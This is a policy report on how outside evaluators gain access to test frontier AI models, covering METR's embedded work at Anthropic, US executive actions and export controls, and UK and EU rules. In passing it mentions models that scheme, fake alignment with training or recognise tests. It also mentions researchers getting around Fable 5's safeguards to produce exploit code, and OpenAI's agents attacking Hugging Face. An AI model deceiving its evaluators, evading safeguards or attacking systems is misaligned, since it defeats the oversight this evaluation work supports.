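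METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. But the developers let it use their models for free, which is worth a lot. METR lost about $600,000 in credits to an attacker in March 2026. If a developer took offense at a report and ended the free access, METR would have to pay for access or test less.

Apollo Research and Irregular have narrower subjects. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model hides the goals it is pursuing. Irregular, a commercial company that raised $80 million from investors in 2025, studies cybersecurity. SecureBio, a nonprofit like METR, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon.

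Large consultancies are now entering the market. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Spread evenly, their combined investment would be at least $400 million a year, far more than METR's $71 million, even if METR spends it all in one year.

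Defense contractors also evaluate AI. Booz Allen, for example, tests systems for its clients and already employs thousands of people with security clearances (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

### How an evaluator gets in

Evaluators have no common procedure for requesting access. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says its members choose when to involve an outside assessor, and how deeply, based on the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. A developer may want an assessor to check the tests it has already run or to try different ones. It may also just need extra specialists during a busy period, which is useful but isn't really oversight.

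The Forum also says that few organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. METR staff have blamed developers' reluctance to share access more than any lack of capacity or expertise at METR. Both could be right, since evaluators learn to test closed models largely by testing them. A newcomer therefore has a problem like that of a company that needs classified work to get a clearance but needs a clearance to do the work.

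The terms can differ even for the same evaluator. METR worked under three sets of terms in 2026, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of a section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misaligned models, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| METR's work | What METR could see | The developer's power over publication |
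|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | The most capable internal models at four companies, and some facts about their use | Companies could obtain redactions, or leave the project without METR announcing it |
| Review of the misalignment section | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part. It did neither |
| Assessment of research acceleration | Extensive internal data, and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR could say that it had done so |

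METR let companies withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report without readers being told. This is troubling because readers could not tell whether a company had never taken part or had left after seeing where the work was heading. METR acknowledges that it offered this option because its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, which affected the project's design. It also removed some supporting details without marking each removal, because it judged that they did not affect its conclusions.

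A developer's veto over a report can matter even if it is never used, because an evaluator who knows about it may write more cautiously from the start. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made only minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and did not alter any conclusions, but outsiders could not see whether the veto had made the original draft more cautious.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

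On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gives them desks, company equipment, and internal tool access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. This is an embedded evaluation, in which the evaluators work inside the developer. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

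Anthropic's criteria for choosing evaluators include expertise and independence. Evaluators should understand how tests can mislead, for instance when a model pretends to go along with its training so that the training won't change it. They should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

METR meets the financial part of this test fairly well. Its operational independence is less clear, since its team now works in Anthropic's offices with Anthropic's equipment. Accenture's position is more awkward, because it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. If much of Anthropic's planned $1 billion goes to Accenture, it will be hard to call the consultancy financially independent.

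METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, but EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides what belongs in each category. A developer acting in bad faith could stretch a category such as commercially sensitive information to hide a lot of embarrassing material.

METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research shows how much a developer can hold back even from a report it supports. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a news summary, says METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have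 been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. The project began two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so later reports may disclose more.

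METR used its freedom to disagree in a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders have little chance of settling that disagreement. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that it could not give the committee the full report or the missing information (White, 2026). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Members of Parliament, like other outsiders, therefore have to rely on METR's judgment.

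### Arguments for embedded evaluation

METR has argued since January 2025 that testing models before release is not enough, because the tests can come too late if the developer already uses the model internally, for example to write code. Evaluators working inside the company can study such a model while it is in use. According to Anthropic, they can also observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and talk to employees. An evaluator who receives a finished model a few days before launch can do very little of this.

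Apollo Research (2026) argues for deeper access, including to a model's internals, partly because some models recognize when they are being tested.

Apollo Research also suggests that an outside evaluator could examine sensitive internals and publish only its conclusion, giving the developer credibility without revealing how its model works. Apollo says developers know their own training runs far better than any outsider could, but understanding how scheming emerges probably takes additional skills. Detecting scheming doesn't help a company stand out from its competitors, so one evaluator could develop those skills and use them at several developers. Apollo warns that one cooperative developer would not be enough, and that this works only if such reviews become normal.

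Apollo would benefit from more of this work, but the argument about pooling expertise is convincing. Publishing only conclusions is a weaker idea, because it moves the public's trust from the developer to the evaluator, which helps only if the evaluator is competent and independent. The redacted METR report came close to this arrangement, and readers could check very little of it.

### The White House accord

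On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent of the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

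The promise later got a deadline. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by December 31, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Auditors hired before the standards exist can check whether a company keeps its own promises, but not whether those promises are good enough.

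Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favored accredited firms, but the question is fair. A company that picks its own safety auditor may prefer one that is easy to please, whereas defense contractors' cybersecurity assessors had to satisfy an accreditor and pass a government inspection.

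### The dispute over who can be trusted

Curi reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers. Critics had also singled out individuals at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members regard AI as a threat to human survival.

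Some evaluators have personal ties to frontier developers. One of the lead outside investigators of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well placed to evaluate models.

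These two criticisms suggest opposite biases. An evaluator who believes AI could end humanity may overstate the danger, while one whose friends work at a developer may be too lenient with it. An evaluator could have both biases, and they would not necessarily cancel out. METR's donors include groups associated with effective altruism, such as Longview Philanthropy, and foundations with no particular connection to it. METR's reviews of Anthropic don't show an obvious lean in either direction, since they called the risk low but questioned the company's claim about its warning threshold.

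SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. The essay cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors. The essay also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

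This last point is the most serious, and it would apply equally to Accenture or Booz Allen. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but METR lacks the legal right of access that stops a bank from sending its examiners home if it dislikes their report.

Replacing METR with someone less connected would not be easy. Elon Musk suggested that US and Chinese developers review each other's models, but they compete so fiercely that this is unlikely. A former adviser to President Trump proposed John Carmack, a celebrated programmer. A White House official told Curi that the companies should agree among themselves on what they want, adding, "These people are not 12-year-olds." Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk management group, welcomed the companies' efforts but said relying on their goodwill was not enough.

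### What current evaluations can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. A separate scale of access levels, AL1 to AL3, describes what an evaluator can see. At the lower assurance levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out serious deception by the company.

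In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of the company's risks. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Several of the report's many contributors work at METR or Apollo, which would gain from a larger market for audits, but its conclusion that current audits are limited is unflattering to both organizations.

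METR's work inside Anthropic goes beyond AAL-1 in some ways, because METR staff could question employees and compare the company's claims with internal data. But the November assessment covered only the speed of research and was not a full audit of the company's safety and security. METR also could not rule out that Anthropic had deceived it, although nothing suggests that this happened.

Even excellent access doesn't guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and asks how to ensure that evaluators' results are useful. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has raised some practical difficulties, according to EconoTimes. Reviewers need expertise in the systems they assess, and inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Another team may also need the model's weights to repeat a test.

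Solaiman also said that an agent consists of a model and the software around it, known as a harness. A weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one. An evaluator with full access to a model's weights could therefore still underestimate its danger by testing it with a poor harness. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations neglect how often models write insecure code and how much their answers vary with the wording of a request. Evaluators with more access would still have to choose to measure both.

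### Developers as gatekeepers

Developers already decide who can enter the frontier evaluation market and on what terms, so a government clearance requirement should be judged against that arrangement rather than against an open market. The government publishes its rules for facility clearances, and sponsors can learn why DCSA rejects their packages. But a developer can turn an evaluator away without giving a reason, and the evaluator generally has no right of appeal.

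Developers have legitimate reasons to be selective about evaluators. Their models are valuable, and METR's security incidents show that even a careful evaluator can make mistakes. But developers also have an interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues worry about companies shopping for favorable auditors and want standard terms of engagement to prevent it. They also suggest a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors. This would have delayed the Anthropic employee's move to METR. It would reduce the conflicts of interest that critics complain about, but also shrink an already small pool of experts.

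An evaluator with a clearance would still need the developer's permission. Unless the law also required developers to admit cleared evaluators, a clearance requirement would only shorten the list of evaluators that developers choose from.

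## Which parts of US frontier AI evaluation are classified?

The US government classifies its benchmark of AI hacking ability and the expert knowledge it uses to test models on nuclear weapons. It also withholds its framework for reviewing new models before release. Private evaluators without clearances can still do most other kinds of testing if a developer gives them access. But in June 2026 the government forced two finished models offline in one evening without using the clearance system.

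### Government testing at CAISI

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has testing agreements with five developers. The first two were OpenAI and Anthropic, which promised access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

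By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they also give regular feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes.

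The agreements allow testing in classified environments, but NIST does not say how many of the 40 evaluations took place in one. The Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. An outside researcher who can't find a result therefore can't tell whether it is classified, commercially confidential or just unpublished.

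### Nuclear secrets and hacking secrets

The clearest case for classified testing is the nuclear work that NNSA began with Anthropic in 2024, which depended on experts with access to Restricted Data. Even there, NNSA could share enough information for Anthropic to build a classifier for its commercial products.

Congress made nuclear weapons data secret, so NNSA had little choice about protecting it. But security researchers routinely publish software flaws, and people without clearances can write good hacking tests. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports results on one such test, ExploitGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley created with OpenAI and other developers.

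A government test of a model's hacking ability could contain secrets, such as unpatched security flaws or techniques that US intelligence agencies use. Keeping the questions secret also stops developers from training their models to pass. But classifying more of it leaves fewer people able to check whether the test is sound.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Much of the order is about defending government networks and critical infrastructure, but section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a process for reviewing new AI models. The lead agencies are the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian ones.

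The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, even though the department had already made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

#### Clause (a): the benchmark

Officials must develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides this after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, others from the War Department. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models pass it.

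The order itself does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so a developer can't tell from the published text whether its next model will count. Outside evaluators can't check the test either. If officials ran a model with a poor harness, for instance, they might underestimate it, and nobody without a clearance could notice.

Officials may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", the only phrase in section 3 that could refer to outside evaluators. It would let evaluators receive the government's results if officials agreed, but it gives them no role in testing.

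#### Clause (b): the voluntary framework

Officials must also work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the definition of a covered model, and can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, much like the terms a developer would want from a private evaluator.

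The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the stated aims of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the White House order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might use covered models to defend themselves. A trusted partner is therefore mainly an early user. A cybersecurity evaluator might qualify, but testing a model's safety is not a stated reason for choosing a partner.

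Approval as a trusted partner is also different from a security clearance. It lets an organization use a particular model early, but nothing in the order entitles the organization to see classified information.

#### Clause (c): no mandatory license

The last clause of section 3 states that the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also includes the standard disclaimer that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so an evaluator shut out of the process or a developer unhappy with a decision could not sue based on the order alone.

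The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary process could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short. It also warns that government systems holding sensitive details about many models would attract hackers. Private evaluators that test models from several developers face the same risk.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that pursued hidden goals, would not become a covered frontier model for that reason. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of advanced AI. That work could include joint testing and research, so the classified part of evaluation may grow.

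### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The government's first major intervention after the order did not use the voluntary framework, which was still unfinished. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for cyber defense.

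Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

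On June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls, which can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

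The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their technique, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but another laboratory could repeat the comparison if it had the Amazon report.

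The administration objected partly to Anthropic's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the issues and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Outsiders could not easily tell which side was right.

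#### How the controls ended

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

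Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If this summary is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when the department imposed the controls. The public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's findings.

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed the settlement's conditions in a letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

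Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It said it would assign technical staff to work with government evaluators and set aside computing power for their tests. It made no similar promise to private evaluators in that announcement, although it gave METR's staff extensive access four months later.

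The directive restricted access by nationality, regardless of whether anyone had vetted the person. At Larkfield, the invented testing company, the French co-founder would have lost access to Fable 5 even if he had been the best person to examine the reported flaw. Most staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, who had presumably tested the model as foreign nationals a few weeks earlier, would also have lost access. Once Anthropic switched the models off, their American colleagues lost access too.

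### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the same day Mythos 5 returned to some US organizations, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models in a limited preview. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and that the government had asked it to start with "a small group of trusted partners" before a wider release.

Accounts differ slightly on the government's role in choosing those partners. OpenAI wrote that their participation had "been shared with the government", while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies. Seeking the government's approval would be a much larger concession by OpenAI than telling officials who would get the model.

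OpenAI judged that Sol, the most powerful version, did not reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI added that no set of tests can capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a gradual release.

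OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The company accepted the delay as the best route to a broad release within weeks. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI approval to proceed.

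The restricted stage lasted about 12 days. The executive order gives the government up to 30 days to review a model before trusted partners receive it, but sets no limit on the length of the trusted-partner stage. A model that spent the full 30 days in review and another 12 with trusted partners would reach the public about six weeks after the government first received it.

The restriction did not exclude outside testers from the preview. OpenAI said that third-party experts had already tried to get past the safeguards and would continue to do so. Private evaluators worked on OpenAI's terms, as they had before the order.

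### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline and kept it secret. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

After a White House meeting with leading technology companies on August 4, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the White House's AI vetting framework would exempt these models. Evaluators would be free to download and test them, but only after release, when the developer can no longer take them back.

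*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that had read the framework were the large ones. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. A large developer that knows the rules can prepare for them while training a model, whereas a smaller one might discover a problem only when it is ready to launch.

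In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts about the framework that were still not public, including which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter a great deal to the UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on early access to American models.

#### The lawsuit

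Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers get them, with no outside oversight.

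Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government's October 30 letter came with an index describing the withheld records. Protect Democracy posted the index online, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through it. The index covers 30 records totaling 60 pages, all of which the government withheld in full.

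| Records | Dates | Pages | The government's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

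The government offered the draft order as its record on legal authority. That draft is nine days older than the order Trump signed, so it might not explain the legal basis for what officials did later, even if the public could read it.

The first of the 28 messages is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's preview began and more than five weeks before the framework was complete. The index describes the partners as approved for access, which fits Axios' account of the GPT-5.6 preview better than OpenAI's milder wording. The government also says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists, which suggests that most trusted partners are developers' customers and that few, if any, are evaluators.

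According to the letter, disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase doesn't match the wording for any of the three classification levels, so readers can't tell from it what clearance an evaluator would need to see the framework.

In the documents it reviewed in early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons. A judge could still order the release of some records, but the framework was apparently still not public as of early December.

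### Is this a licensing system?

Critics with very different politics say that the administration's steps amount to a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that no single step created one, but argues that together they let the administration set the standard for new models, choose who gets them early and decide when the public can have them. It also argues that other developers would hesitate to refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic, which the Defense Department had also designated a supply-chain risk.

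In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". He dislikes formal approval like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, but thinks the AI process might be worse. Drug regulators must give technical reasons tied to specific risks, under powers that Congress has defined, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately over an unpublished standard.

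The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group on the right, published *What Should Be Done* in 2026. When Trump signed the order, the paper's author predicted that the voluntary program would work as compulsory approval, and sees the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The administration's best answer is section 3(c), which expressly bars reading the section as authorizing a mandatory license. Officials also presented the export controls as a response to one company's behavior. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

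Just Security, a legal website, disputes the critics' fears on different grounds, arguing that the administration could not lawfully impose a licensing requirement without authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block an attempt. This is less reassuring about export controls, which the government already had the power to use. The controls took effect immediately, and the dispute ended before Anthropic had much reason to go to court.

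The critics are right about the two cases in June, when the government stopped one developer from offering its models and another waited for official approval before a broad launch. A developer that must wait for permission or risk losing access to the market is in much the same position as a company that needs a license.

But two cases are weak evidence of a permanent system, and both came before the framework was finished. The critics' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all reacting to the same few events. The 28 messages show that officials were still approving trusted partners in mid-September, but not whether a developer could release a covered model without approval and suffer no consequences. Such a release would be strong evidence that the program is voluntary in practice.

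The parties disagree less about whether the government should ever intervene. The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that makes the process transparent and fair. The administration also has some grounds for caution. Sobhan reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons.

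### What uncleared evaluators can still do

No published rule requires a private evaluator to have a clearance before testing an unreleased model. The table below separates work that involves classified information from work that requires someone else's permission.

| Work | Clearance needed? | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a model's answers against nuclear weapons data | Yes | The Energy Department's cooperation |
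| Running or reviewing the government's hacking benchmark | Yes | An official who agrees that the evaluator needs to see it |
| Testing an unreleased model for a developer | No published requirement | The developer's consent |
| Auditing a developer under the September accord | No published requirement | A contract with the developer |
| Testing a model with downloadable weights | No | Enough computing power |

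Private evaluators can write their own hacking tests, and those tests may be as good as the government's. However, an evaluator could not compare its results with the classified threshold. It might conclude that a model was too dangerous to release and not know whether the NSA agreed or, if it disagreed, why.

The 30-day review could even help private evaluators. If a developer gave them the model at the same time as the government, they would have about 21 working days to test it, slightly more than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues recommend for a thorough evaluation and far more than the few days they often get now. It is unclear whether the order allows this, because it doesn't define what counts as releasing a model to other trusted partners. If giving a model to an evaluator counts, private testing would have to wait until the government had finished.

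Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge carries an additional risk for people without clearances, because Restricted Data can be secret even if the government neither owns nor controls it. An evaluator who got a model to produce a correct warhead design could therefore hold legally secret information without being able to tell that the design was correct. Evaluators without a link to NNSA would probably do better to avoid such questions.

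The accord that six companies signed in September may create the most new work for uncleared firms. Each company is to hire what the text calls an "independent external auditor" to assess whether its internal controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). An auditor could do this without a clearance, but could not check whether the company had followed the secret framework unless the government let the auditor read it.

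## How do the UK and the EU admit outside evaluators?

Neither the UK nor the EU generally requires a security clearance to test frontier AI models. The UK relies on a government institute, which vets people according to their jobs and needs developers' permission to test. The EU can order a developer to give outside experts access to its model, and it screens those experts mainly for independence from AI companies. But approval from the UK or the EU does not give an evaluator access to a model or benchmark that the US government has closed to foreigners.

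### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute has about 200 staff, according to the job notice for its director. It gives models hacking exercises, measures how much they could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and tries to get past their safeguards. It has also published Inspect, the software that runs many of its tests, so private evaluators can use it too.

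No law obliges a developer to give the institute access to its models, so Anthropic could leave it out of the pre-release round for Mythos 5.1. The institute's lack of legal power may also make developers more willing to cooperate. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that developers are reluctant to give access to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator.

#### Vetting people and companies

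According to AISI's careers page, vetting requirements vary by role, and some roles need none. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. The two lower levels of national security vetting, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, a much more intrusive level, usually requires ten years. It includes a full review of the person's finances and a long interview covering relationships and drug use, and it can take over six months, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank.

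These rules are more open to foreigners than US rules. In the United States, the French co-founder of Larkfield, the hypothetical testing company, could get only a limited authorization, which is rarely granted. The UK institute could hire him for a technical job, and he could usually apply for Security Clearance after two years in the country.

British vetting also covers people who never read classified documents. The Institute for Government says that Developed Vetting applies to anyone whose role would let them do as much damage as someone with direct access to the most sensitive material. In principle, the government could therefore vet an employee or contractor who handles a developer's unclassified model weights.

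A British company needs a Facility Security Clearance, formerly called List X status, to keep material classified Secret or above on its own premises. As in the United States, it needs a sponsor to get one. If its staff work only at a government site, they may need just personal vetting.

#### The assurance roadmap

The UK government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025, recognized that private assurance firms often cannot get enough information about the systems they assess, partly because developers worry about security and commercial secrets. It proposed that a group of experts and industry bodies work out what information assessors need and develop voluntary professional standards. The roadmap covers AI assurance in general, including ordinary business software, and gives evaluators no right of access to frontier developers.

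Hurel and colleagues describe the same problem in frontier AI, where developers restrict access because of security concerns and evaluators then lack the information they need to do their work properly.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers over developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and other information. If that information is not enough to judge whether a developer is obeying the law, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model. The office can also investigate "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most advanced models.

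The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include model weights, source code, the computers that host the model and everything the developer's employees can reach. The Commission can demand this access, whereas METR needed Anthropic's agreement to get "employee-like access". The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging, which would stop the company from learning the test questions.

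In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the European market. To do so, it must point to a risk of serious damage and make a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. Such a ban could be as disruptive as the American export controls of June 2026, but developers can read the conditions for one in advance.

#### Choosing the experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call or ordinary procurement, or from a standing list or its scientific panel of up to 60 specialists who advise on the Act. If a majority of its members agree, the panel can also trigger an investigation by sending the AI Office a formal alert.

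Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources that the expert shares with an AI company. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. The developer under evaluation can object to an expert, but the Commission need not dismiss the expert unless it finds the objection convincing.

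The panel has a stricter rule on contracts. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) excluded anyone employed by an AI provider or under contract to one. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience and had to declare relevant jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years.

These rules could exclude some of the best-qualified people, who often gained their experience under contract to developers. Larkfield's co-founder has the right nationality for the panel, but he might have to give up his company's contracts with developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic to join it. American clearance investigators would instead worry about his ties to France.

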